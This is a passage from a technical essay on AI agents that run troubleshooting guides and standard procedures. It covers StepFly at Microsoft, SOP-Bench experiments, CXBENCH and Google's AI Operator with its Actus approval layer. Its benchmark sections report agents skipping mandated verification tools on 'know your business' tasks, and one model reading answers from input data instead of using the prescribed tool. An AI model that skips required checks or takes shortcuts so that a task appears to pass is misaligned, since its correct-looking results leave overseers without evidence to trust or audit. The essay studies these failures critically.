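The agent must also be able to observe the facts. PLANEX took Shakey's sensor readings as given and did not gather more data when it couldn't tell whether a fact was true. The failover agent can't safely accept either U or L without checking. *ToolGate* (2026) blocks a tool unless its precondition holds in a trusted record of the current state, which helps only if the record is correct. An agent that records the primary as isolated because the isolation command returned no error has the same kind of evidence as the relief valve light gave at Three Mile Island. Trying to place an order on the old primary would be a better test.

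The third requirement is known effects, because each kernel assumes that the remaining steps will have the effects listed in their descriptions. At the end of their paper, Fikes and his colleagues suggested that if an action keeps failing to produce a stated effect, the system should remove the effect from the description, narrow the preconditions or repair the action itself, but they had no algorithm for doing so. Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's description and abandons the run if they don't match, since a wrong description also makes the checks on later steps unreliable.

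### Missing preconditions and wrong goals

Even an executor that meets all these requirements can test only the facts on its list. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a failover that went wrong because of a condition not on the list. GitHub, which hosts software projects, used a program called Orchestrator to switch databases automatically. On 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut off its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. In response, Orchestrator promoted database servers on the West Coast.

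The shop's two checks would probably have passed, because the East Coast primaries were unreachable from the rest of the network and the West Coast copies were only seconds behind. But GitHub's applications were still on the East Coast, and many could not function with the delay of sending every change across the country. Engineers couldn't switch back, because each coast now held changes that the other lacked (954 of them in one of the busiest East Coast database clusters). They put the safety of the data ahead of a quick recovery, and service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

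GitHub wrote that Orchestrator had "behaved as configured". The configuration lacked a precondition that a new primary must be in the same region as the old one. After the incident, GitHub planned to add it. PLANEX with the shop's triangle table would have done no better. Once traffic was reaching the promoted servers, it would have treated its goal as met and stopped, while many users still could not use the site.

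A goal can also be wrong for the situation. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes a method for choosing an agent's tools by their preconditions and effects, and notes that the method still needs a target state even when those descriptions are accurate. Suppose an engineer at the shop isolates a healthy primary for five minutes of maintenance, and the resulting alert starts the failover agent. The replica is up to date, so {isolated, L} is true and the agent promotes the replica. Every fact the agent tested was correct, but the shop only needed to wait for the engineer to finish.

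## Microsoft's troubleshooting guides and the StepFly agent

PLANEX could test whether a plan still applied because Shakey's programmers had written out every precondition and effect, but operations teams mostly write their guides in prose. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues reported in *AutoTSG* (2022) that Microsoft had more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, which over 60,000 engineers used each month. StepFly, an agent built by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, runs such guides after a language model has converted the prose into a graph of steps. Its behaviour therefore depends on the quality of the guides and on whether the model converted them correctly.

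### What engineers complained about

Shetty and colleagues collected 428 comments that engineers had left on 394 guides over four months. Of these, 367 came with a thumbs-down. Two researchers sorted the comments by their main point, and their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.907. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

| Main point of the comment | Share | Typical wording |
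|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | 32% | "please provide examples" |
| A link is broken | 13% | "link leads to '404 - not found'" |
| Information is wrong or misleading | 11% | "steps didn't work" |
| The text is hard to read | 10% | "confusing terminology" |
| The page is hard to use | 10% | "badly formatted query" |
| The page is empty | 7% | "this page is empty" |
| The content is outdated | 7% | "deprecated" |
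| The guide doesn't address the problem | 4% | "nothing useful here" |
| Other | 5% | "nice page" |

These are shares of comments, so they don't show how many guides have each defect. Engineers notice a broken link immediately, but they can miss an outdated threshold for years if the query that contains it still runs.

Even so, the guides seem to help. Urgent incidents took about 13 hours on average to mitigate when engineers had opened a guide and about 19 hours when they hadn't. Some of that gap may be because teams write guides for recurring problems, which are probably easier to fix anyway.

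AutoTSG was an early attempt to turn guides into programs that engineers could run. A classifier labelled each statement as a command, a database query, an ordinary instruction or another type, with 89% accuracy. Small generated programs then extracted the parts of each statement, such as a command's parameters or the condition in an "if" sentence.

After that project, *Introducing TSGen*, a Microsoft blog post (Genkin, 2026), still described guides with missing steps, outdated information and ambiguous instructions. TSGen uses a model to write new guides for engineers and agents from records of past incidents, and teams have published dozens of them. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Microsoft system that includes a command in a generated guide only if an engineer typed exactly the same text in an earlier incident. Its guides were less well received.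 Of 26 engineers, 61.5% rated the results positively for clarity, 42.3% for accuracy and only 23.1% for completeness. When asked whether they would adopt the new guide with minor edits, only three of the 13 who answered said yes. Copying commands exactly is a sensible way to prevent invented ones, but it can't recover a step that nobody wrote down.

### Five classes of defect

Readers' comments reveal only the defects that someone reported. In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the text of 92 guides from nine teams. They chose frequently used guides for high-traffic services and excluded any that needed specialised tools, so the sample is probably easier to automate than Microsoft's guides as a whole.

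Most of the guides had 5 to 15 steps and about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the longest had 30 steps and some exceeded 10,000 tokens. They contained 405 query templates, which are database queries with blanks for an incident's details. The templates averaged 27 lines, with the longest at 109, and made up over a third of the guides' text.

Two researchers and two site reliability engineers labelled the defects. After they had all practised on ten guides, two of them read each guide line by line and labelled it independently. A third person decided the roughly 12% of cases where discussion didn't settle a disagreement. Agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.78 overall. It was highest for faulty database instructions, at 0.85, and lowest for unclear wording, at 0.72. An agent can't reliably stop at every ambiguity if careful human readers sometimes disagree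 about what is ambiguous.

The labellers sorted the defects into five classes. The examples here are invented:

| Class | Defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and precision | A vague reference, or a step nobody can act on | "Make sure the service looks normal" |
| Control flow | A missing or wrong next step | "If there was a deployment, go to step 4", with nothing for the other case |
| Data flow | A missing input, or one of unknown origin | "Run the query for the affected region", when no step identifies the region |
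| Database instruction | A broken query, or missing connection details | A query that doesn't name its database |
| Presentation and structure | Poor formatting, or an unmarked ending | "This is a known issue", followed directly by the next step |

An experienced engineer can work around most of these without much thought. But when a guide doesn't mark where to stop, an agent may keep investigating a problem it has already identified, and a later step could then lead it to a different conclusion.

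Missing inputs can be hard to spot when they affect only one branch. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) gives a medical example. The first step retrieves the medical record and reports any chronic disease, but only for patients with a high risk score. The second step cross-checks every patient's use of care, which may need the record. The workflow doesn't retrieve the record for low-risk patients, so a reviewer who tests it on a high-risk patient won't see the problem.

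### A guide for a drop in availability

Mao and colleagues describe one real guide in detail. Engineers use it when a large online service becomes less available, meaning that fewer of its requests succeed.

1. Query the service's logs for the top trending exception, a type of software error.
2. Compare it with a list of known exceptions. If it is on the list, stop.
3. Look for a cause in recent code changes:
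   - 3.1: Check for ongoing deployments of new code.
   - 3.2: Find the relevant code changes.
   - 3.3: Retrieve the full record of where the exception arose.
   - 3.4: If it arose in a recently changed file, recommend undoing the release.
4. Look for a cause in the upstream service that this one depends on:
   - 4.1: Retrieve the availability figures for both services.
   - 4.2: Calculate the correlation between them. If it is high, transfer the incident to the upstream team.

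If there is no deployment at 3.1 or no relevant change at 3.2, the engineer skips to step 4. If the correlation at 4.2 is low, the diagnosis ends without finding a cause and an engineer takes over the investigation.

This last ending is an escalation that the author planned. The engineer who takes over already knows that the exception isn't on the list, that the code checks found no culprit and that the upstream service doesn't seem responsible. But the run reaches this ending only if every check comes back negative, so a misleading positive sends it elsewhere. For example, a network fault can make two services lose availability together, and the upstream team will then receive an incident it can't fix.

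Even in step 1, the engineer must copy 11 parameters by hand from the incident report into a 51-line query.

### How StepFly runs a guide

StepFly's first stage uses TSG Mentor, a language model given writing guidelines and examples of labelled defects, to reformat the guide and mark likely problems for the author to fix. Mao and colleagues tested it on the guides they had labelled by hand, each time leaving the guide under test out of the examples. They counted a flag as correct if it named the right class of defect within five lines of the right place. 85% of its flags were correct (its precision), and it found 78% of the labelled defects (its recall). The author still has to find the defects it misses and supply the missing information, since a model can detect that a step lacks a region without being able to determine which region the author meant.

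In the second stage, a language model converts the guide into a directed graph. Each step becomes a point in the graph, with a one-sentence description and one-way links to the steps that may follow. A link can have a condition. In the availability guide, step 3.1 has a "yes" link to 3.2 and a "no" link to 4.1. The graph can't contain loops. StepFly keeps the original guide alongside the graph, so the model that later carries out a step can still read the author's words.

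The model also turns each query template into a small program. The agent supplies a value, such as "test" for the server group, and the program inserts it into the tested query. Agents that write the whole query themselves sometimes ignore the template, drop a condition or get the syntax wrong. A prepared query prevents those mistakes, but the agent can still supply a wrong value, as the S3 engineer did in 2017.

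The third stage begins when an incident arrives. A scheduler releases a step only after it has determined whether each incoming link applies, and only if at least one does. A model called an executor then carries out only that step. It has the guide, the incident report and the results so far, and it reports which outgoing link to follow. Large results go into a separate store. In one incident, a query returned 394 rows, and the executor received a description of the columns and three sample rows.

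The scheduler retries a failed step up to a set limit, then closes every link out of it. If the deployment records are unreachable at step 3.1 of the availability guide, a scheduler that follows the published rules will end the run there, without reaching the upstream check or the ending that calls in an engineer. Engineers can see the failure in the log, but the guide's author would do better to add a separate link that sends the run to a person when the check can't be completed.

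### How well it worked

Mao and colleagues tested StepFly on 15 of the guides and 80 real incidents whose diagnosis they already knew. A run counted as a success only if its sequence of steps and its conclusion both matched the human label, so the score measures whether the agent followed the guide as well as whether it reached the right conclusion.

They compared StepFly with two general agent designs. In ReAct, a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The other baseline was based on TaskWeaver, which divides the work between two agents and handles data in code. A third comparison was StepFly without its prepared queries. The table gives the percentage of successful runs with each model and the model's release date:

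| Method | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Grok-3 (February 2025) | GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 66.9 | 72.5 | 61.3 | 71.3 |
| TaskWeaver | 72.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 80.0 |
| StepFly without prepared queries | 81.9 | 85.6 | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| StepFly | 92.5 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 94.4 |

Prepared queries added more than 10 percentage points with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini but only 2.5 with GPT-4.1, which was already good at writing queries. Newer models may gain even less.

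The graph probably explains much of the remaining advantage. ReAct's runs often ended early because the agent announced its next step and then didn't call the tool, while TaskWeaver's main problem was running the wrong steps. A scheduler that follows a graph addresses both problems. However, the comparison doesn't include a version of StepFly without the graph, and StepFly also differs from the baselines in how it stores data and divides work.

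StepFly still failed about one run in 18 with GPT-4.1 and one in six with GPT-4.1-mini. The gap between the models suggests that a lot can go wrong within a step even when the order of steps is fixed.

A bigger limitation is that experienced engineers had thoroughly revised all 15 guides before the test. An organisation that gave StepFly unrevised guides would probably get lower success rates.

Microsoft also uses a prototype of StepFly, which more than 170 monitors from over 70 teams trigger hundreds of times a week. Mao and colleagues report that the median time to mitigate an incident fell by about 34%. This is encouraging, but without a controlled comparison it's hard to know how much of the improvement is due to StepFly.

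### When the conversion is wrong

StepFly's design assumes that a model can work out what a guide's prose means before an incident starts. Mao and colleagues checked this by comparing the extracted graphs with reference graphs. The model found over 99% of the steps. About one in 11 of the links it produced was wrong, so a graph with a dozen links would have about one wrong link before anyone reviewed it. About 8% of the conditions were also wrong. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because engineers made the reference graphs by correcting a model's drafts and may have left some of the mistakes in place.

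Step 3.1 of the availability guide refers to "ongoing deployments", and how the model interprets that phrase could change the result. Suppose a deployment finished ten minutes before availability dropped. An engineer would probably count it, since new code often causes trouble soon after release. If the model turns the phrase into the condition "a deployment is in progress now", the run will skip the rest of step 3 and never examine the faulty file. If the correlation at step 4.2 is also high, the incident will go to the upstream team, and the log will show that every step followed the graph.

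The executor at step 3.1 has the original text and might interpret the condition more generously, but it can't follow a link that is missing from the graph. Some ambiguities also remain after the conversion. If the guide gives no number for a "high" correlation, the executor will have to choose one during the incident.

If the route is settled in advance, a person can review it without time pressure, and the agent will handle the same situation the same way on every run. But a mistake that the reviewer misses will recur in every similar incident until somebody notices.

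Other tests suggest that links are generally harder to extract than steps. In *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a few examples to learn from and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.769 for actions but only 0.434 for links between consecutive steps and 0.302 for conditional links. These scores are much lower than StepFly's, partly because the test compared wording strictly and could reject a correct link that the model had phrased differently. The documents also hadn't been revised the way Microsoft's engineers revised theirs.

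Software can easily check that a graph is well formed, but a well-formed graph can still send the agent to the wrong step. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model writes a simple description of the workflow and an ordinary program converts it into the final format. This made 99–100% of the outputs valid, and the remaining errors were errors of meaning, such as missing parts or wrong values.

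Using a second model to check the meaning helps a little. Ying and colleagues simulated many runs through each graph to find dead ends, and had a model compare the branches with the source text. The score for conditional links rose from 0.302 to 0.357. Their checker reported only branches that clearly contradicted the text. That may be reasonable for improving a score, but a runbook's author most needs to see the ambiguous branches, which the checker ignored.

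*COVENANT* (2026) is more cautious. When its compiler can't determine how two parts of a workflow fit together, it marks the connection as unresolved. StepFly's graph records each step's number, description and outgoing links with their conditions, so it has no obvious place to record uncertainty. Guessing is riskier when no later step corrects mistakes. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model converts a written brief into the record that tracks an agent's progress, and any errors it makes enter that record uncorrected.

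In StepFly, the guide's author reviews the graph. *PADME* (2025), which describes another system that turns procedures into graphs, argues that experts can find errors in a graph with much less effort than in raw text. This seems plausible, and the author knows best what an ambiguous sentence meant. But someone who overlooked a case when writing the guide may overlook it again in the graph. Reviewing the graph against concrete cases would probably be more effective. For example, the author could be asked where the graph leads if a deployment finished ten minutes before the drop, and whether that is the right place. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* uses test cases in a similar way, with a language model as the judge.

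Experts who deliberately rewrite a procedure can still change it in ways they didn't intend. To save time, Mao and colleagues worked with engineers to revise seven of the 15 guides so that independent steps could run at once. With up to five executors, this cut the running time by about half on average. In the availability guide, steps 2, 3 and 4 now start together, and the first to reach a conclusion ends the run. The change is attractive because about 73% of this guide's incidents had an upstream cause, which the original order checks for last.

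The new version is equivalent to the original only if no more than one check can reach a conclusion, though the researchers consider the two equivalent. The original order gave priority to code changes, perhaps unintentionally, and the rewrite removed that priority. If the service has a faulty release and its availability also correlates with the upstream service's, the original runs the code check first and the engineer receives a recommendation to undo the release. In the parallel version, the correlation check may finish first and send the incident upstream. In several of the test incidents, step 4.2 found a high correlation while step 3 was still running.

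For now, such mistakes do limited harm because StepFly mainly diagnoses incidents. It reads logs and measurements, and engineers review its conclusions before acting to mitigate the incident. A wrong link will usually waste their time or send the incident to the wrong team. If StepFly could undo releases itself, the same link could lead it to remove working code while the real fault continued.

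## Giving an agent the whole procedure or one step at a time

StepFly's executor works on one step at a time but can still read the whole guide. A developer could instead give the agent the full procedure and let it decide how to work through it, or show it only the current step. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared these two options over 15,475 runs. Agents followed the procedures more closely when they saw only the current step. But the three stronger models got slightly fewer answers right overall, and all four models did much worse on some procedures with many branches.

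### Procedures from SOP-Bench

The procedures came from *SOP-Bench*, a public benchmark from Amazon (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026). Experts drafted procedures for tasks such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and checking that a business customer is legitimate. A language model refined the drafts and generated the tools and test cases, and experts checked the results. The current version has 2,411 tasks from 12 business domains. Each tool returns a result that the developers stored in advance, so the tools never time out or change their format as real tools do.

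In *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), an agent succeeds at a task if its final answer matches the recorded one. Two common agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48% in the first version of the benchmark. In the 2026 version, with newer models and a revised set of tasks, the best averages for those designs were 68% and 72%. The best score on each procedure ranged from under 60% for the business checks to 100% for patient registration.

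Some of the steps are vague. The patient procedure requires staff to "validate life_style_risk_level within parameters" but doesn't give the parameters. The test data still imply a cut-off, because among the sample patients with valid insurance, one with medium risk is registered and one with high risk is not. An agent must guess the cut-off or get it from a tool, and one that stopped to ask would get no credit. SOP-Bench therefore tests whether an agent reaches the expected answer, not whether it recognises an unclear instruction.

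### What the requirement keywords added

Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures using the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY in capitals. Bradner's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (1997) defined these words for people writing internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. Some developers now use the same words for agents. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, from the makers of an open-source toolkit, recommends them for controlling an agent "without rigid scripting".

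To measure the effect of the rewriting, Schabert and Peters gave DeepSeek V3.2 several versions of the same procedures:

| Version of the procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text | 61% |
| Original text with a list of tools added | 62% |
| Rewritten text, all at once | 83% |
| Rewritten text, one step at a time | 78% |

In early trials, adding only the capitalized keywords made almost no difference. The rewrite that produced the jump from 61% to 83% also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, stated the thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. For example, it replaced "calculate the safety data sheet score" with an instruction that the agent MUST call a particular tool.

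A keyword like "MUST" can make a step compulsory without making it clear. An agent that reads "You MUST confirm that the risk is within parameters" is no more certain what the parameters are. Most of the gain probably came from settling questions that the original text had left open, though the experiment didn't test the thresholds, tool names and special cases separately.

### How the comparison worked

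Schabert and Peters ran their main experiment on 13 of the 14 domains in SOP-Bench's public release. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: the small Ministral 3 8B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

In half of the experiment, the agent received the whole rewritten procedure in its standing instructions. In the other half, it had to call a tool that returned only the first step. The agent carried out that step, reported the result in a fixed format and received the next one. A server controlled the sequence, so the agent couldn't look ahead or change the order of the steps. But the server moved on when the agent reported that it had finished a step, without checking that it had.

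Both halves of the experiment used the same wording for the procedure, but the step-by-step agents also got extra advice, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hiding later steps from the effects of shorter instructions and this advice.

Schabert and Peters used four measures:

- **Task success** is the share of all runs with a correct final answer.
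- **Adherence** is the share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools.
- **Grounded success** is the share of all runs that were both correct and adherent.
- **Path consistency** is the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls, averaged over the domains.

If N is the set of tools expected for a task and C is the set the agent called, a run counts as adherent when

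|C ∩ N| / |N| ≥ 0.5

Under this measure, an agent on a task that needs six tools can call only three of them, in the wrong order and with the wrong inputs, ignore what they return and still count as adherent. Schabert and Peters chose this loose threshold because some tasks allow several valid routes. They left one domain, video annotation, out of the pooled results because its routes varied too much even for this measure.

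### Better adherence, but not always better answers

The table shows the results for the other 12 domains. Each arrow goes from the result with the whole procedure to the result with one step at a time, and the last column shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Grounded success | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
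| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

The share of runs that reached the correct answer without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of this drop follows from the design, since an agent has to work through the steps to receive them all. The models could still have reported steps as finished without doing them, but they mostly did not.

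Ministral was the only model with a statistically significant gain in grounded success. About two-thirds of that gain came from answers it would probably have got right anyway but now reached by following the procedure. Its 2.3-point rise in task success could be due to chance, but the three declines in task success were all statistically significant. With the stronger models, an organisation gets slightly fewer correct answers but gains a record of what the agent did at each step.

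The improvement in adherence is also less certain for the stronger models. If a run has to include every expected tool, adherence falls from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. This stricter measure is imperfect because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. Researchers can infer them from successful runs, but a list based on one delivery method makes the other look worse.

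When agents received one step at a time, path consistency rose clearly only for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5. On the dangerous goods procedure, GLM 5 went from six different sequences of tool calls to one. Ministral followed the procedure more often, but it used more distinct sequences, mainly on branching procedures.

Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1–2.9 times as much as giving the whole procedure at once, because each step sent the accumulated conversation through the model again. Caching would reduce the extra cost. In the experiment, Kimi K2.5 with the whole procedure achieved 85.5% grounded success at $0.021 per run, while DeepSeek V3.2 with single steps achieved 79.0% at $0.058. An organisation that mainly wants accuracy might do better to change the model before changing how it delivers the procedure.

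### Correct answers that bypassed the checks

The business-verification procedure, called "know your business", had by far the most correct answers from agents that hadn't followed it. Schabert and Peters report that these agents called none of the prescribed verification tools. These are the numbers of correct answers on its 90 tasks:

| Model | Whole procedure | Of these, without the checks | One step at a time | Of these, without the checks |
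|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

A bank that looked only at the final answers would think DeepSeek V3.2 had done well, even though about half of the model's correct decisions had no evidence from the checks to support them. If criminals changed how they presented their companies, the agent's guesses might become much less accurate, and the bank would have no record of checks to help it find out why.

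But making DeepSeek V3.2 go through the steps didn't turn its guesses into properly supported answers. Before the change, it had 37 correct answers with the checks done, and afterward it had 35. Kimi K2.5 rose from 37 to 54, still well short of its original total of 71. Perhaps the details of each business made the expected answer easy to guess, or perhaps the tools and procedure sometimes led the agents to wrong answers. The published figures aren't enough to tell.

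Clearer instructions may also make guessing easier. When DeepSeek V3.2 received the original text, 0.3% of its correct answers came from runs that didn't follow the procedure. That share rose to 5.1% with a rewritten text that spelled out the thresholds. The rewrite still raised grounded success by 17.8 points, though task success rose more, by 21.8.

### Why branching procedures suffered

Giving agents one step at a time helped most where they had been ignoring the procedure. On traffic spoofing, a fraud-detection procedure, grounded success rose by 39.8 points on average, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from 9% to 68%. It lowered grounded success most on two procedures with complicated decisions, by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 points on the harder of two referral-abuse detection procedures, which has seven possible enforcement actions.

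Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the agent's inability to look ahead, the same problem that PLANEX's kernels guarded against in the database failover. If the runbook mentioned the 10-second limit only in the instruction to promote the replica, an agent given one step at a time would isolate the primary before it saw the limit, but an agent given the whole runbook could notice it in time.

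Some of the measured loss on video classification may come from the scoring. For this procedure and for customer service, Schabert and Peters inferred the expected tools from correct runs in which the agent had the whole procedure, which favours giving the whole procedure. Without these two domains, giving one step at a time raised grounded success by an average of 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, and made almost no difference on average for the other two models.

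In Schabert and Peters' system, the agent still had to work out which branch applied. Software can choose the branch instead, as in StepFly's graph. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 703 simulated customer-support conversations. After each tool call, the program evaluated a condition, such as whether the risk level was "acceptable", then gave the agent the instructions and tools for the next task. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of tool-call inputs that were correct.

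GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.564 with the whole procedure to 0.717 with this system. The type of conversation made a large difference:

| Type of conversation | Whole procedure | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works normally | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When nothing went wrong, GPT-4o did equally well with the whole procedure or one step at a time. The benefit of giving one step at a time came almost entirely from conversations in which the agent had to stop. Agents given the whole procedure often carried on after a tool had failed or without information that the next step required. All the models in this test date from 2024, so newer ones may gain less. Agents given one step at a time also had fewer tools to choose from at each step, which probably helped. Nandi and colleagues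 found that removing 20 irrelevant tools from a set of 26 raised one agent's success on video annotation from 21% to 37%.

A third test found a different pattern for weaker models. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a separate but similarly named benchmark, SOPBench. The researchers converted each procedure into a program of short functions, then showed the model either the whole program or only the function it was working on. On banking tasks, showing only the current function raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 86.4% to 92.8% but cut GPT-4o-mini's from 75.2% to 48.8%. GPT-4o-mini often kept running checks after it had completed the customer's request.

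This seems to conflict with Ministral's gain. The agents in this system had to manage their own moves between functions, whereas Schabert and Peters' server just sent the next step. That difference can't be the main explanation, because weak models did not do significantly worse when they had to manage the same moves but could see the whole program. For now, a team with a small model would have to test both methods on its own procedures.

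Yu, Yin and colleagues also tried a compromise, showing the model the current function first and the complete program below it. Over 819 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.2% with the complete program alone, 91.0% with the compromise and 92.9% with only the current function. The improvement came from correctly refusing requests that the procedure didn't allow, while performance on permitted requests barely changed. For a strong model and a procedure with many branches, the compromise looks attractive because it gives over half the benefit and still lets the agent look ahead.

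### Two faults that careful agents repeated

An agent that follows a procedure closely will also follow its mistakes. In early trials of the customer-service procedure, agents given one step at a time scored 14 points lower than agents given the whole text. The agents' reports on each step led Schabert and Peters to a mistake in steps 9 and 10, where the agent decides whether to mark a case as resolved or escalated. The escalation rules came first, so the agents applied them before considering whether the problem was already solved.

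For example, suppose the first rule is to escalate any customer who has lost service, but the agent has just restored service and the second rule fits better. An agent that applies the rules in order would send the case to a person even though there is nothing left to do. It might notice that the second rule fits better if it can see both, but it has no reason to wait if it receives only the first.

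A second AI agent examined the failed steps and put the rule for resolved cases first, which took less than a minute. The gap shrank from 14 points to 4, and Schabert and Peters traced the rest to another fault in step 9. However, they corrected the procedures using evidence only from step-by-step runs and reused the same tasks in the main experiment, so the final comparison may somewhat favour step-by-step delivery.

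The other fault was in the tool that the agent uses in the warehouse-inspection procedure to check whether a package's barcode matches the order. The result determines the later steps. The simulated tool reported a match whenever the purchase-order number was even, but the benchmark's recorded answers relied on separate barcode data, which contradicted the tool in 62 of 150 tasks (41%). Even a perfect agent that trusted the tool could score at most 58.7%.

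DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it received one step at a time, and the step records showed that it had followed the procedure in every run. When it received the whole procedure, it scored 57% because it read the barcode result directly from the task's input data instead of using the tool. Without the step records, the agent that followed the procedure would have looked less capable. Schabert and Peters excluded this domain from their main experiment.

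The same fault may have affected other results. Nandi and colleagues' best agent scored 69% on warehouse inspection, which is above the limit for an agent that trusts the tool. The limit may have been different for their 200-task version, but some of that agent's correct answers could also have come from ignoring the tool.

In a real warehouse, neither response would be good enough. The input data conflicted with the tool's output for the same package, and the agent should have reported this to someone who could find out which was wrong. Reporting it would not count toward task success either.

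Schabert and Peters conclude that strict delivery makes the results of a good procedure better and those of a bad one worse. A mistake in the procedure recurs on every run, as a wrong link in StepFly's graph does. This makes the fault easier to find if somebody compares the results with what should have happened, which the benchmark's recorded answers made possible. Many organisations have no such answers, and they could assume that all is well because the log shows every step completed correctly.

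### Compliance that tool calls cannot show

Counting tool calls also misses duties that an agent has to carry out in conversation. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. A customer phones to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank wants written confirmation. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, the bank must tell the customer this and give an address for the confirmation. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one of them had given this notice.

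The benchmark has 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It scores the outcome and the process separately. Fixed rules check things like the order of events, and a language model judges whether the agent said what it was required to say. A run fails on process if it fails any applicable check, which is much stricter than requiring the agent to call half of the expected tools.

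Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, completed 840 runs in total. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but only 13.8% of runs also passed every process check, so four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one rule. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome and 5.7% also passed every process check. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 also passed every process check in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%.

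These figures depend heavily on the language model that acted as judge. Of the 466 runs that failed only on process, 329 failed solely because of its verdict. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of the 120 runs they both reviewed. It passed 33 of them and the expert passed 27, so if anything it was slightly lenient. But the researchers had used those runs to refine the judge, so agreement could be lower on new ones. The researchers also caution that failing one of their checks doesn't by itself mean an agent broke the law.

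The benchmark didn't compare whole procedures with single steps, so it can't show whether giving the agent one step at a time would have prevented these failures. It did test another control. Normally, the agent could only draft a dispute or other request, and software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, the share of runs that passed both tests fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, mostly because of checks on the submission itself. Without those checks, the share was 18.3%, which was not significantly different from 20.8%. The software could ensure that the customer confirmed a request before it went through, but GPT-5.4 failed the other requirements about as often with this control as without it.

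## On-call agents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In the banking test, software held GPT-5.4's requests until the customer confirmed them. The big cloud companies use similar approval steps for agents that respond to failures in live systems, where a wrong action can cut off users. Google and Microsoft also let their agents act without approval in some circumstances.

### One incident at Google

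AI Operator is the agent that responds first to alerts from Google's live systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes its design. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. The paper doesn't follow a real incident from start to finish, so the incident here is invented, but its stages match the paper's account.

Suppose a video service starts returning errors. The service runs in several cells, which are separate groups of machines, and a load balancer divides users' requests among the cells.

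1. An alert reaches AI Operator, which starts several investigations in parallel. One processes the logs, another examines the state of the machines and a third inspects dependent jobs.
2. The results suggest that one faulty cell is producing all the errors.
3. AI Operator chooses a mitigation, which is to drain the cell by taking it off the load balancer's list.
4. AI Operator can't do this itself, so it sends a request to Actus, a separate service that carries out changes for agents.
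5. Actus checks the request, then either drains the cell or asks an engineer for approval.
6. AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, its work is finished. If not, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

If AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, or the incident falls outside its safe operating limits, it immediately escalates to an engineer. It also posts the whole investigation to Google's incident page, so the engineer doesn't have to start again. Engineers can follow the agent's reasoning at each step and redirect the agent.

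AI Operator follows playbooks less strictly than StepFly follows its guides. It can draw on playbooks, "skills" that explain how to mitigate a particular problem, and examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents, using whichever are available. Google therefore gives the agent a lot of discretion in its investigation but strictly limits what it can do afterwards.

### What Actus checks

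Actus offers agents a list of registered mitigations, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent picks one, and Actus fills in the necessary parameters and produces an exact plan. This gives the model fewer chances to enter a wrong value. Actus then runs several checks:

| Check | What Actus needs to know | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | What the action would change | Requests would move from the drained cell to the others |
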